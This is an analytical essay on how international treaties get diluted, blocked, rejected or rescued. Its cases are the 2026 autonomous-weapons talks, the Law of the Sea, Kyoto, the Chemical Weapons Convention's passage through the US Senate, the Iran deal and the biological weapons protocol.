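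The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The day before, Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to observer organisations such as the European Union taking the floor, and that this could delay the conference by a day or more.

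Most of the governments present wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. The record of how their proposal was weakened over the next few days is unusually clear. The wording in the table comes from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He plainly favours a treaty, but the outcome he describes matches other reports.

| When | The proposal | What it had lost |
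|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with brackets around the operative parts and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | Agreement that there would be negotiations |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | Most of the new rules |
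| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The commitment to a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate" an instrument | The word "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions |

The majority made several concessions overnight, hoping to win the support of Russia and the United States. After each one, the two governments could ask for another, and they lost nothing by refusing, because without a decision there would be no treaty talks. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but Putnam's work suggests that a negotiator would also say this to get more concessions, and nobody else in the room could check it at two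 in the morning.

Under the final decision, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the dispute to differing views of the law. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most of the other governments thought that the laws of war were not written with machines choosing targets in mind. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

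Both views are defensible. For the first time in twelve years of talks, states have promised to draft something. But the choice of legal form will also need consensus, so Russia and the United States can refuse again in 2028, after the others have spent two more years on the text. Everyone now knows this, which will probably affect the drafting from the start.

### Ways round a block

A vote would have changed the result in Geneva. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties, so if all 98 had voted in favour they would have had 77 per cent, more than two-thirds. But states need to agree on a voting rule before they know who will lose by it. The plastics committee left the question open in 2022, and by 2024 the governments that expected to lose a vote would not allow one. A voting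 rule can help even if nobody uses it, because a delegation that may be outvoted has a reason to compromise. However, outvoted states can refuse to join, and for the plastics treaty they might include several of the largest producers.

Supporters can also move a blocked text to another forum, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty and with the nuclear test ban after India blocked it in 1996. This works best when the text is finished and a large majority supports it. The General Assembly has already taken up autonomous weapons, voting 166 to 3 in December 2024 for a resolution that arranged consultations in New York. But there is no finished treaty for it to adopt, so for now a change of forum would mean starting the drafting again, with the same powerful states still opposed.

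The third option is for willing states to write their own treaty. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, agreed on tighter rules for landmines but not on a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

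The landmine ban avoided dilution because its supporters did not need the objectors' consent. A treaty without the great powers also suited landmines, because a country that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers and children whether or not those powers join. A limit on plastic production would be less effective without the big producers, since factories could expand in countries outside the treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty among willing states might set a standard that others come to respect, as the landmine ban did for some states that never joined, but its members would still face armies that had accepted no limits.

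Even the landmine ban has run into this problem. Russia never joined, and it has used mines heavily in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

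## When a new government rejects its predecessor's text

A country can help write a treaty for years and then elect a government that rejects it. The United States did this with the Law of the Sea in 1981 and the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Both treaties entered into force without it. Other governments eventually rewrote the parts of the Law of the Sea that the United States disliked, but they saved Kyoto by making concessions to the remaining countries.

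### The seabed rules of 1980

The UN conference on the law of the sea began in 1973 and covered navigation, fishing, pollution and the seabed. Seabed mining was the hardest subject. Lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters. In 1970 the General Assembly had declared this area "the common heritage of mankind" without defining the phrase. Developing countries wanted an international body to do all the mining, while the Western industrial countries wanted it only to issue licences.

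In 1976 Henry Kissinger, secretary of state in a Republican administration, proposed a compromise that several developing countries had first suggested. A company would apply for an area large enough for two mines. It would get one site, and the new seabed authority would reserve the other for the Enterprise, an international mining company. Kissinger agreed that the Enterprise should also get start-up money and technology.

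Elliot Richardson led the American delegation from 1977 to 1980. His *Law in the Making* (1981) counts 120 significant changes in favour of the Western industrial countries, and fifteen against them, in the three years after the low point of the talks. One set of changes narrowed the duty to share technology. A company would have to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise only after its own contract was in effect, and only if the Enterprise had tried and failed to buy what it needed on the open market. The price would have to be commercially fair, with arbitration if the two sides disagreed, and the duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

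Richardson thought the Enterprise might never use this power. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the mining negotiations, wondered why developing countries needed compulsion if the technology was so easy to buy, and why industrial countries minded a clause that nobody would invoke. Both sides were probably thinking about precedent. American officials worried that developing countries would demand similar clauses in other treaties.

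In the summer of 1980 delegates settled the last big dispute, over voting in the seabed authority's council. They expected to finish the treaty the following year.

### The review of March 1981

On 2 March 1981, six weeks after Ronald Reagan became president and a week before the next session, his administration announced that it was not ready to conclude the treaty and would review the text. Five days later it dismissed the acting chief negotiator, George Aldrich, and two other senior officials left with him. The conference met twice that year without negotiating on the seabed. In a paper for the National Security Council (1982), American agencies acknowledged that the conference had been close to agreement on mining until the review. American support therefore collapsed late in the negotiations, and the new government had not simply inherited a deadlock.

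The mining companies had helped bring about the review. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman who wanted a treaty, told a symposium in February 1982 that the Republican platform had in effect promised to scuttle the treaty unless other countries agreed to significant changes. He said that people who shared the position of the American Mining Congress, the industry's association, had got that promise into the platform (Buderi and Caron, *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea*, 1985).

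Leigh Ratiner, an adviser to the new American delegation, gave other reasons at the same event. Two-thirds of the parties could amend the mining rules after a future review conference and bind the United States without its consent. The draft guaranteed three of the 36 council seats to the socialist countries and none to the United States. Ratiner also said he had warned officials in 1977 that the Senate would never approve such a treaty. If so, the text was unacceptable to the Senate well before the election, but he was defending his employer's policy when he said this. Canada's delegate, Alan Beesley, replied that negotiators had kept influential members of Congress informed since 1977. He thought the new government saw the American interest differently, although the interest itself had not changed.

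It is less clear that the companies gained from the refusal. They wanted exclusive rights to particular sites, and the agencies noted that only an international agreement could provide these. The agencies thought companies would probably need subsidies to mine under the draft treaty. But if the United States were the only major country outside it, the legal and political risks meant that large-scale mining under American licences would almost certainly need subsidies too. Metal prices were too low to justify mining in any case. The companies therefore lost little by waiting, which in Fearon's model puts a party in a strong position to hold out.

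### A vote in 1982 and a repair in 1994

The Reagan administration returned to the talks in January 1982 with six objectives, including an end to compulsory technology transfer. Its delegation first set out its objections in a paper so broad that, as the State Department's draft *Report of the United States Delegation* (1982) admits, many delegates doubted the Americans were serious. In March the delegation presented a thick set of amendments known as the Green Book. Eleven smaller Western states then wrote a compromise. The Americans considered its proposals on technology and contracts a usable basis for talks, but it did not address the limits on production. The developing countries refused to discuss anything outside the compromise, and real bargaining over the mining rules lasted a day and a half.

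The conference made some late concessions. It gave companies that had already spent $30 million on exploration a protected claim to their sites, subject to conditions. Richardson had called such protection essential to the industry's support. The conference also guaranteed a council seat to the largest consumer of seabed minerals. The United States still demanded a vote, and on 30 April the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted no, while Britain, West Germany and most of the Soviet bloc abstained. In July Reagan announced that he would not sign the treaty.

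By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, enough for it to enter into force a year later. Almost all were developing countries, and they had neither the money nor the technology to run the mining system they had voted for. The Cold War was over, and few governments still wanted an internationally owned mining company. These changes made it possible to revise the mining rules, and the UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on a revision since 1990.

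| American objection | The 1982 treaty | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory technology transfer | Companies had to sell to the Enterprise in certain cases | The Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Limits on production | A ceiling tied to world demand for nickel | No ceiling |
| Amendments without American consent | Three-quarters of the parties could change the mining rules after a review conference | The council must agree by consensus |
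| No guaranteed council seat | A seat for the largest consumer of the minerals | A seat for the country that had the largest economy in 1994, if it joins |

Where the two texts conflict, the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) prevails over the original convention. Any state that joins the convention now accepts both. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within three years of the agreement. The revision worked for them, but it came twelve years after the vote on the convention, when developing countries had less reason to defend the old rules. The same changes might not have been possible in 1982.

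### Why the United States is still outside

President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate in October 1994. The foreign relations committee approved them in 2007, but the full Senate has never acted on them, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote no, which was enough to block the two-thirds majority a treaty needs.

Supporters argue that the 1994 agreement met all of Reagan's objections (UNCLOS Debate, *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*). Opponents reply that parties must still cooperate in promoting technology transfer. Some also object to membership itself. Groves (2012), in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, argues that American law already provides a framework for mining and that joining would put companies under an unaccountable international body. Rewriting clauses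 cannot satisfy that objection. But the senators who opposed joining in 2012 mostly had not bargained in 1982, so their refusal does not show that Reagan's objections were insincere.

The United States also loses little by staying out, because the navy gets most of what it wanted from the treaty without a Senate vote. In 1983 Reagan announced that the country would respect the convention's navigation rules, which his own agencies had found acceptable, and later administrations have kept that policy.

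### Kyoto's early warning

American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol stated their conditions before the treaty was written. Governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the next climate agreement would set new targets only for industrialised countries. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate passed the non-binding Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It opposed signing any agreement that lacked scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*).

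In October 1997 Clinton promised to accept no binding obligations unless "key developing nations meaningfully participate", according to a resolution of the Wisconsin Legislature. Six senators joined the American delegation at Kyoto that December, according to *Global Climate Change* (1998), a speech by Senator Byrd, who co-wrote the Senate's Byrd-Hagel resolution. Even so, the United States accepted a target of 7 per cent below its 1990 emissions, while developing countries accepted no targets. Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

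The Senate had announced in advance which agreements it would ratify, which Putnam calls its "win-set", and the administration signed a text outside it. The administration may have hoped that developing countries would accept targets later, but they did not.

The Kyoto Protocol left many of its rules unfinished, and governments met in The Hague in November 2000 to complete them. They disagreed mainly over how far countries could meet their targets with credits for carbon absorbed by forests and farmland, or by paying for emissions cuts abroad. The United States wanted generous rules, which the European Union feared would let countries avoid cutting their own emissions. On the last night John Prescott, Britain's deputy prime minister, worked out a compromise with the Americans, but other European ministers rejected it. The United States had held its presidential election before the conference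 opened, but nobody yet knew who had won.

In March 2001, four months before his government refused the biological weapons protocol, George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. He objected that Kyoto exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the US economy. These objections matched the two Byrd–Hagel conditions, and the deal on forests proposed in The Hague would have met neither condition.

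### How the American exit gave Russia a veto

To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The official figures in UNFCCC (1997) give total emissions for that group of about 13,728 million tonnes. The United States emitted 4,957 million tonnes, or 36.1 per cent of the total, while Russia accounted for 17.4 per cent and Japan for 8.5 per cent.

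| Industrialised countries that stay out | Share the others can supply |
|---|---|
| Russia alone | 82.6% |
| The United States alone | 63.9% |
| The United States and Japan | 55.3% |
| The United States, Japan and Australia | 53.2% |
| The United States and Russia | 46.5% |

At first, no single country could block the protocol, not even the United States. After the United States left, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia. Japan had nearly as much power, because it needed only one partner to block the treaty, even one as small as Denmark. This leverage gave several governments a reason to ask for more.

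Japan and Russia won concessions at two conferences in 2001. In Bonn that July, governments let Japan count up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year from managing its forests towards its Kyoto target. That is about 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 4 per cent of Japan's 1990 emissions, when its whole target was a cut of 6 per cent. Governments also set no numerical limit on buying credits abroad, and put off deciding whether penalties for missing a target would be legally binding. The European Union had refused the Americans similar leniency on forests eight months earlier. In Marrakesh in November, governments raised Russia's forest allowance from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, which is about 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 5 per cent of Russia's 1990 emissions.

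Russia hardly needed the extra allowance to comply. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them by about a third. It could sell the unused part of its quota, but the American exit had removed the largest likely buyer. That exit gave Russia more power over the treaty but left it with less to gain, and either could explain why it waited.

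Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for its entry, after dropping a demand that Russia raise its domestic gas prices to export levels. President Putin said the same day that this was bound to help Kyoto and that Russia would move faster towards ratifying. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005. This is good evidence of hold-up, because Russia ratified within months of getting something it wanted, but it is not conclusive. Both sides had commercial reasons for the trade deal, and Russia did not join the WTO until 2012.

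### Would finishing sooner have helped?

Finishing a treaty before an election does not necessarily protect it from a new government, though negotiators often rush to finish for that reason. If the law of the sea conference had finished in 1980, President Carter could have signed the treaty, but the Senate would almost certainly not have voted on it before he left office. Reagan could then have kept the treaty from the Senate and announced that he would not join, which would have ended the limited duties that come with signing. Clinton signed Kyoto more than two years before he left office, but that did not stop Bush from rejecting it. A deal in The Hague would probably have fared no better, because it would not have met the Senate's conditions.

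The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is better evidence that haste helps. Governments ratified it so quickly that it entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. He announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's notice rules kept it in until November 2020. Haste worked because President Obama joined without asking the Senate, so the treaty bound the United States before he left office, whereas an early signature alone would have achieved much less.

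These cases also don't show that haste produces the texts that new governments reject. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* recounts that Kyoto's negotiators left the hardest questions to the final days and hours, but the exemption for developing countries dated from 1995. The mining rules had taken seven years to negotiate, and the technology clause originated in a Republican's offer. In both cases the next government's objections were already public, one set in a party platform and the other in a Senate resolution. Negotiators with a year left before an election would probably do better to work on such objections than on the speed of the drafting, although meeting them may lose the support of other countries. Developing countries, for example, would probably have refused Kyoto if it had set targets for them.

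### In force, but with what effect?

Whether governments act on a treaty does not depend only on whether it is in force. The European Union passed its emissions trading law in 2003, before it was clear whether Russia would ratify Kyoto, and the market opened in January 2005, a month before the treaty took effect. Canada ratified Kyoto, but its emissions were more than 15 per cent above the 1990 level when it gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, largely in countries without targets. Saving Kyoto preserved its rules and the carbon markets built on them, but it did not bring in the largest emitter, and the concessions weakened the other countries' obligations.

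The effect of the mining rules is harder to judge, because low metal prices had made mining unattractive with or without a treaty. The International Seabed Authority, which the convention created, has issued 31 exploration contracts but still has no rules for commercial mining. Its 172 members ended their 2026 assembly without agreeing on any, as wallstreetONLINE's *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln* (2026) reports. More than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

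The United States is meanwhile acting alone under a law that Congress passed in 1980 as an interim measure until an international system was in place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). Richardson believed the law had helped the talks in 1980 because it showed developing countries that the West had an alternative. The law has since given American governments a way to license mining without joining the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for an American licence and permit to mine in international waters. The company expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If the government grants the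 permit, investors will have to decide whether the legal risks that worried American agencies in 1982 still matter.

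## When a legislature must approve

The United States came close to an involuntary defection over the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the Senate nearly rejected a treaty the government wanted. The convention bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, gives its members ten years to destroy their stocks, and opens chemical plants and military sites to international inspectors. Ronald Reagan's officials designed most of the inspection system, and George H. W. Bush's government signed the treaty in January 1993, a week before Bill Clinton became president. Clinton, the Pentagon and the chemical industry also supported it, and Congress had already ordered the destruction of America's chemical weapons in 1985. Even so, Clinton called off a Senate vote in September 1996 because he expected to lose it. The Senate approved the treaty seven months later, five days before it came into force.

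Much of the inside account of how the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention comes from people who campaigned for it. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, are blunt about the Clinton administration's mistakes but give little credit to the opponents' arguments.

### How an easy vote became a hard one

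Clinton's officials spent ten months of 1993 on a dispute about tear gas. The treaty forbids riot-control agents as a "method of warfare", and they had to decide whether that ruled out using tear gas to rescue a downed aircrew from a crowd of soldiers and civilians. They did not send the treaty to the Senate until November, and MIT Technology Review blames a passive White House and a leisurely Senate for the loss of the following year. In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress from the Democrats, and Jesse Helms, a conservative from North Carolina who opposed the treaty, then became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

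Rejecting a treaty takes 34 senators, but Helms could stop this one by himself. Treaties normally reach the full Senate through the committee he chaired, and the Senate usually schedules its debates by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. The constitution's rules on treaties don't show that a committee chairman can block one.

In 1995 Helms also held up the convention and the appointment of ambassadors to press for merging three independent foreign policy agencies into the State Department. That December Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, negotiated an agreement that the committee would release the convention by the end of April 1996. Helms then drafted a resolution of ratification, the document in which the Senate gives its consent, with more than twenty conditions. Some of these would have postponed American membership indefinitely. Richard Lugar, a Republican who supported the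 convention, and several colleagues wrote a milder version, which the committee adopted by 12 votes to 6.

### Conditions nobody could meet

The convention does not allow reservations to its articles (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1996). A reservation exempts a state from part of a treaty, and the negotiators feared that governments would use reservations to avoid inspections. The Senate could still attach conditions, which bind the president without changing the treaty's text. Most conditions require a report or record how the United States interprets a clause. But a condition can also block ratification by requiring the president to wait for something that will never happen.

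The Senate had agreed to vote on the chemical weapons treaty by 14 September 1996. On 9 September Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defence secretary, gave senators a list of more than fifty former officials who opposed it. The White House sent John Holum, the head of its small Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to answer him. On 11 September Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, wrote to Trent Lott, who had replaced him as the party's Senate leader in June. Dole said that a chemical weapons treaty had to be "effectively verifiable and genuinely global".

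After that letter, the treaty's supporters expected two amendments, according to *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention*, a speech by the Democratic senator Claiborne Pell (1996). One would have barred ratification until the director of central intelligence certified "high confidence" that his agencies could monitor compliance. Pell said no director could ever certify that, because people can make chemical weapons in small spaces with simple equipment. The other would have made the United States wait for Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria to join, in effect giving five hostile governments a veto over American membership. On 12 September the administration asked Lott to withdraw the treaty.

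### What the opponents got right

The opponents had serious arguments as well as tactics. James Woolsey, then director of central intelligence, had told the Senate that he could not claim "high confidence in our ability to detect noncompliance, especially on a small scale". Spring (1996) quoted him in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and added that the treaty's enforcement depended on a Security Council where Russia and China could veto sanctions. Spring also argued that states outside the treaty would gain a military advantage over members that gave up their weapons.

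Supporters conceded that inspectors would miss small violations, but replied that the treaty only had to expose militarily significant cheating in time to respond, and that secret programmes would be even harder to spot without declarations and inspections. Woolsey himself called the treaty a new tool for his agencies. The argument about military advantage was weaker, since the United States was going to destroy its stockpile anyway. Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote, "In this case, we give up nothing" (Crowe, in *A Pact Critical to the Nation's Security*).

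Later events supported both sides. Libya, Iraq and Syria all eventually joined, as Pell had predicted such states might, and by 2023 the members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But North Korea has never joined, and Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin again in 2017. The same year, Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks. In 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent from a secret Soviet programme that opponents had cited in 1997.

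Spring's estimate of the cost to business has held up less well. He wrote that more than 7,700 American plants might have to report or accept inspections, at a direct cost of up to $200 million a year. The government put the number of firms at about 2,000, most of which would only have to report once a year roughly how much they produced. Opponents also cited the worries of a federation of small businesses, but the federation then said publicly that it did not oppose the treaty.

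### The clock that Hungary started

The convention would take effect 180 days after 65 countries had ratified it, no matter which ones. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, so the treaty would start on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had ratified it by then.

Missing it would have had consequences, because a country outside the convention cannot sit on the Executive Council, which supervises the inspections, and its citizens cannot work as inspectors. Members must also restrict their trade in certain chemicals with non-members, a rule meant for countries like Iraq that would have applied to American companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that this could put $600 million a year in sales at risk, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry strongly supports CWC*. The industry wanted the treaty and so had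 good reason to quote a high figure, but $600 million was only about 1 per cent of the $60 billion that American chemical companies had earned from exports in 1995.

Opponents called the deadline "artificial", because the United States could join at any time after 29 April (Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*). They had a point, because a delay of a few weeks would have cost exporters little. The ban on trading the more dangerous of these commercial chemicals with non-members would begin only three years after the treaty took effect. But the delay would have left Americans out of the meetings that set up the new inspectorate, and the Senate might not have acted soon after letting the date pass.

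### The price of a vote

The deadline made Clinton act, but his opponents also knew from it when he would be most willing to make concessions. Krepon calls the fixed date a "double-edged sword" (in his chapter of Krepon and colleagues). In January 1997 Lott asked Clinton to submit changes to two other arms control treaties for the Senate's approval. Helms listed his own priorities, including the agency merger, United Nations reform and a national missile defence.

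The bargaining over the treaty itself took about sixty hours. White House officials met a group of nine Republican senators, most of them hostile or sceptical, while Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, negotiated separately with Helms. Biden and Helms had agreed on 23 conditions by mid-April, and the number reached 28 on 17 April. That day Lott and the Democratic leader announced that the Senate would vote the following week. The same day, Clinton approved a plan to merge the agencies, which went further than a bill he had vetoed a year earlier. Holum's agency, which had argued for the treaty when nobody more senior would, was one of those the plan would abolish. Clinton denied that the two decisions were connected, but his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters that he would not believe the denial if he were in their place.

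Helms's conduct only partly fits the test for hold-up. He demanded the merger in exchange for letting the Senate vote, and he allowed the vote once he got it. But he then voted against the treaty, so his opposition to it was real. The merger secured a vote, but Clinton still had to find 67 senators to support the treaty.

On 17 April the Senate also passed, 53 to 44, a Republican bill against chemical and biological weapons. The bill applied only within the United States, but it let senators who opposed the treaty show that they had done something about poison gas. On 23 April Dole appeared at the White House and endorsed the treaty. The next day Lott announced his support, citing a letter in which Clinton promised to be "prepared to withdraw" if other members used the treaty's clauses on defensive aid and chemical trade to spread chemical weapons. *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*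 (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) includes the letter.

Five disputed conditions went to separate votes, and the Senate rejected them all. One would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. Thirty-four senators voted for it, enough to defeat the treaty if they had all opposed it in the final vote. Only 26 senators voted against the treaty that evening, so at least eight supported both the condition and the treaty. An impossible condition is attractive because it allows a senator to block a popular treaty and still vote for it, but attaching one takes a majority, which is more than the 34 votes needed to reject a treaty outright.

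The final vote was 74 to 26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. Krepon thinks the treaty would probably have failed without Lott. Smithson, writing in the same volume, thinks Lott had little influence on the result and credits Lugar and John McCain. Both could be right, because Lott controlled whether the Senate voted but, according to several senators, did not lobby for the treaty when it did.

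### What the conditions changed

A legislature can attach conditions to its approval, an option between the plain yes and no that Putnam describes. The conditions can change what its own country will do under the treaty without giving the other members a chance to negotiate the change.

Many of the 28 conditions did little harm. They required reports to Congress, limits on American costs and better protective equipment for troops. One dealt with the Australia Group, about thirty countries that coordinate their controls on chemical exports. The president had to certify that the treaty would not weaken those controls, and recertify this every year. If he ever could not, he had to ask the Senate for a resolution of continued adherence, as the Arms Control Association notes. The Senate would then be able to reconsider a treaty it had already approved.

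The conditions on inspections were more serious. One required the government to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, if the owner of an American site refused a challenge inspection, which a member can request at short notice when it suspects cheating. Another banned inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Krepon feared that China, Russia and Iran would copy this ban, making violations much harder for inspectors to prove. He blames White House staff for conceding it before anyone had insisted on it, though Smithson reports that Senate staff wanted it to protect trade and security secrets. The treaty already contained safeguards for confidential samples.

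So the United States joined on time, but on terms that weakened the inspections it had helped design. The other members had no practical remedy, since they could hardly turn away the country with the world's second-largest declared stockpile over a rule about laboratory samples.

### Why April differed from September

Nearly everything that might explain the reversal changed in the same seven months.

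| | September 1996 | April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential election | Eight weeks away | Over |
| Start of the treaty | No date, about four ratifications short | 29 April |
| Clinton's effort | Left mostly to Holum | The president telephoned senators, and cabinet members campaigned |
| Chemical industry | In favour, with a letter from 53 executives | In favour, with heavier lobbying |
| Retired commanders | Some on Weinberger's list of opponents | 17 in favour, including two from that list |
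| Agency merger | Refused | Agreed |
| Senate resolution | 7 conditions and 11 declarations | 28 conditions |

The industry's support cannot explain the difference by itself, because the industry backed the treaty from the start. The 53 executives warned in August 1996 that staying out would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Their warning probably mattered more once the treaty had a start date, and company lobbyists also worked harder in 1997, visiting senators to contradict claims about lost trade secrets.

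The effects of the election and the deadline are harder to separate, because Hungary's ratification set the deadline five days before Americans voted. The end of the campaign was not enough by itself, since Helms kept blocking the treaty for more than five months afterwards, until twelve days before it was due to take effect. But the election probably explains Dole's change of mind better than his stated reason, that the 28 conditions had met his concerns. In September he had asked for reliable verification and worldwide membership. The 28 conditions provided neither, and the Senate voted down proposed conditions that would have required them. Parachini (1997) adds in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* that several Republicans could not have handed Clinton a victory during the campaign, whatever they thought of the treaty.

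Clinton's own effort was partly a result of the deadline, so it does not count as a separate cause. Even with the deadline, officials postponed the meeting to approve their campaign plan four times and held it only in mid-December, when a quarter of the 180 days had passed. Parachini pointed out in 1997 that the nuclear test ban had neither a firm starting date nor an industry with money at stake, and the Senate rejected it two years later. That fits the idea that a firm date and an industry's financial stake saved the chemical treaty, but the test ban also lacked Republican authors and had weaker military support.

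### Going round the Senate

Krepon predicted in 1997 that future administrations would look for "creative ways around senate gridlock". Barack Obama did so with the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection, and in return the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions. Nobody signed the deal, and Obama treated it as a political commitment that did not need the Senate's consent. His secretary of state, John Kerry, had bargained with Helms over the chemical weapons treaty twenty years earlier. Asked why the Iran deal was not a treaty, Kerry told a House committee that getting one through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

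Congress still insisted on a say, and in May 2015 it passed a law giving itself time to reject the deal. Obama could veto a rejection, so opponents would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. In September, 58 senators voted to move to a final vote on rejecting the deal, two fewer than Senate rules required. The other 42, all Democrats or their allies, had blocked the rejection. If the deal had been a treaty, it would have needed 67 votes in favor, 25 more than it had.

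The deal was also easier to leave. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He did not need a vote or have to give the other governments notice. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

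The 2015 Iran nuclear deal might not have lasted much longer as a treaty. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving six months' notice, without asking the Senate. Needing 67 Senate votes may protect an agreement more than its legal form does, because the president has to win over part of the other party. Clinton made major concessions to win 29 Republican votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no later president has tried to leave it. No Republican senator backed the Iran deal, and the next Republican president abandoned it. But a treaty that can win 67 votes is likely to be popular already, which would help it survive in any form. Iran and two-thirds of the Senate would probably not have accepted the same deal in 2015, so Obama's alternative was no agreement. The deal he made led Iran to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad and held back its nuclear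 programme for more than three years.

The power to restore UN sanctions survived Trump's exit because it had a different legal basis, a binding Security Council resolution endorsing the deal. The resolution let any participant bring back the sanctions without facing a veto. The United States tried to do so in 2020, but most of the council said it had lost that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, succeeded in 2025.

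## When industry resists inspection

American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, although it opened their plants to foreign inspectors. Governments were then also negotiating a protocol on inspections for biological weapons, and American drug and biotechnology companies wanted as few inspections as possible. The United States rejected the resulting protocol in July 2001, citing the risk to company secrets as one of its reasons. Participants and scholars still disagree about whether the companies, the American government or other countries caused the negotiations to collapse.

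### A mandate with four purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so whether a government is breaking the ban depends largely on what it intends. In 1991 the United States blocked talks on inspections, arguing that no international body could verify the ban, and agreed only to a technical study. Bill Clinton's administration shared these doubts but thought a protocol could deter cheating by making suspicious work harder to hide.

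A special conference agreed the mandate for the talks in September 1994. The mandate combined the aims of countries that wanted different treaties, according to *The BWC Protocol* by Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001. Western governments wanted ways to check compliance and better versions of the voluntary declarations that states already made. Russia insisted on definitions and "objective criteria". Developing countries insisted on measures to carry out Article X, in which members promise to share biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

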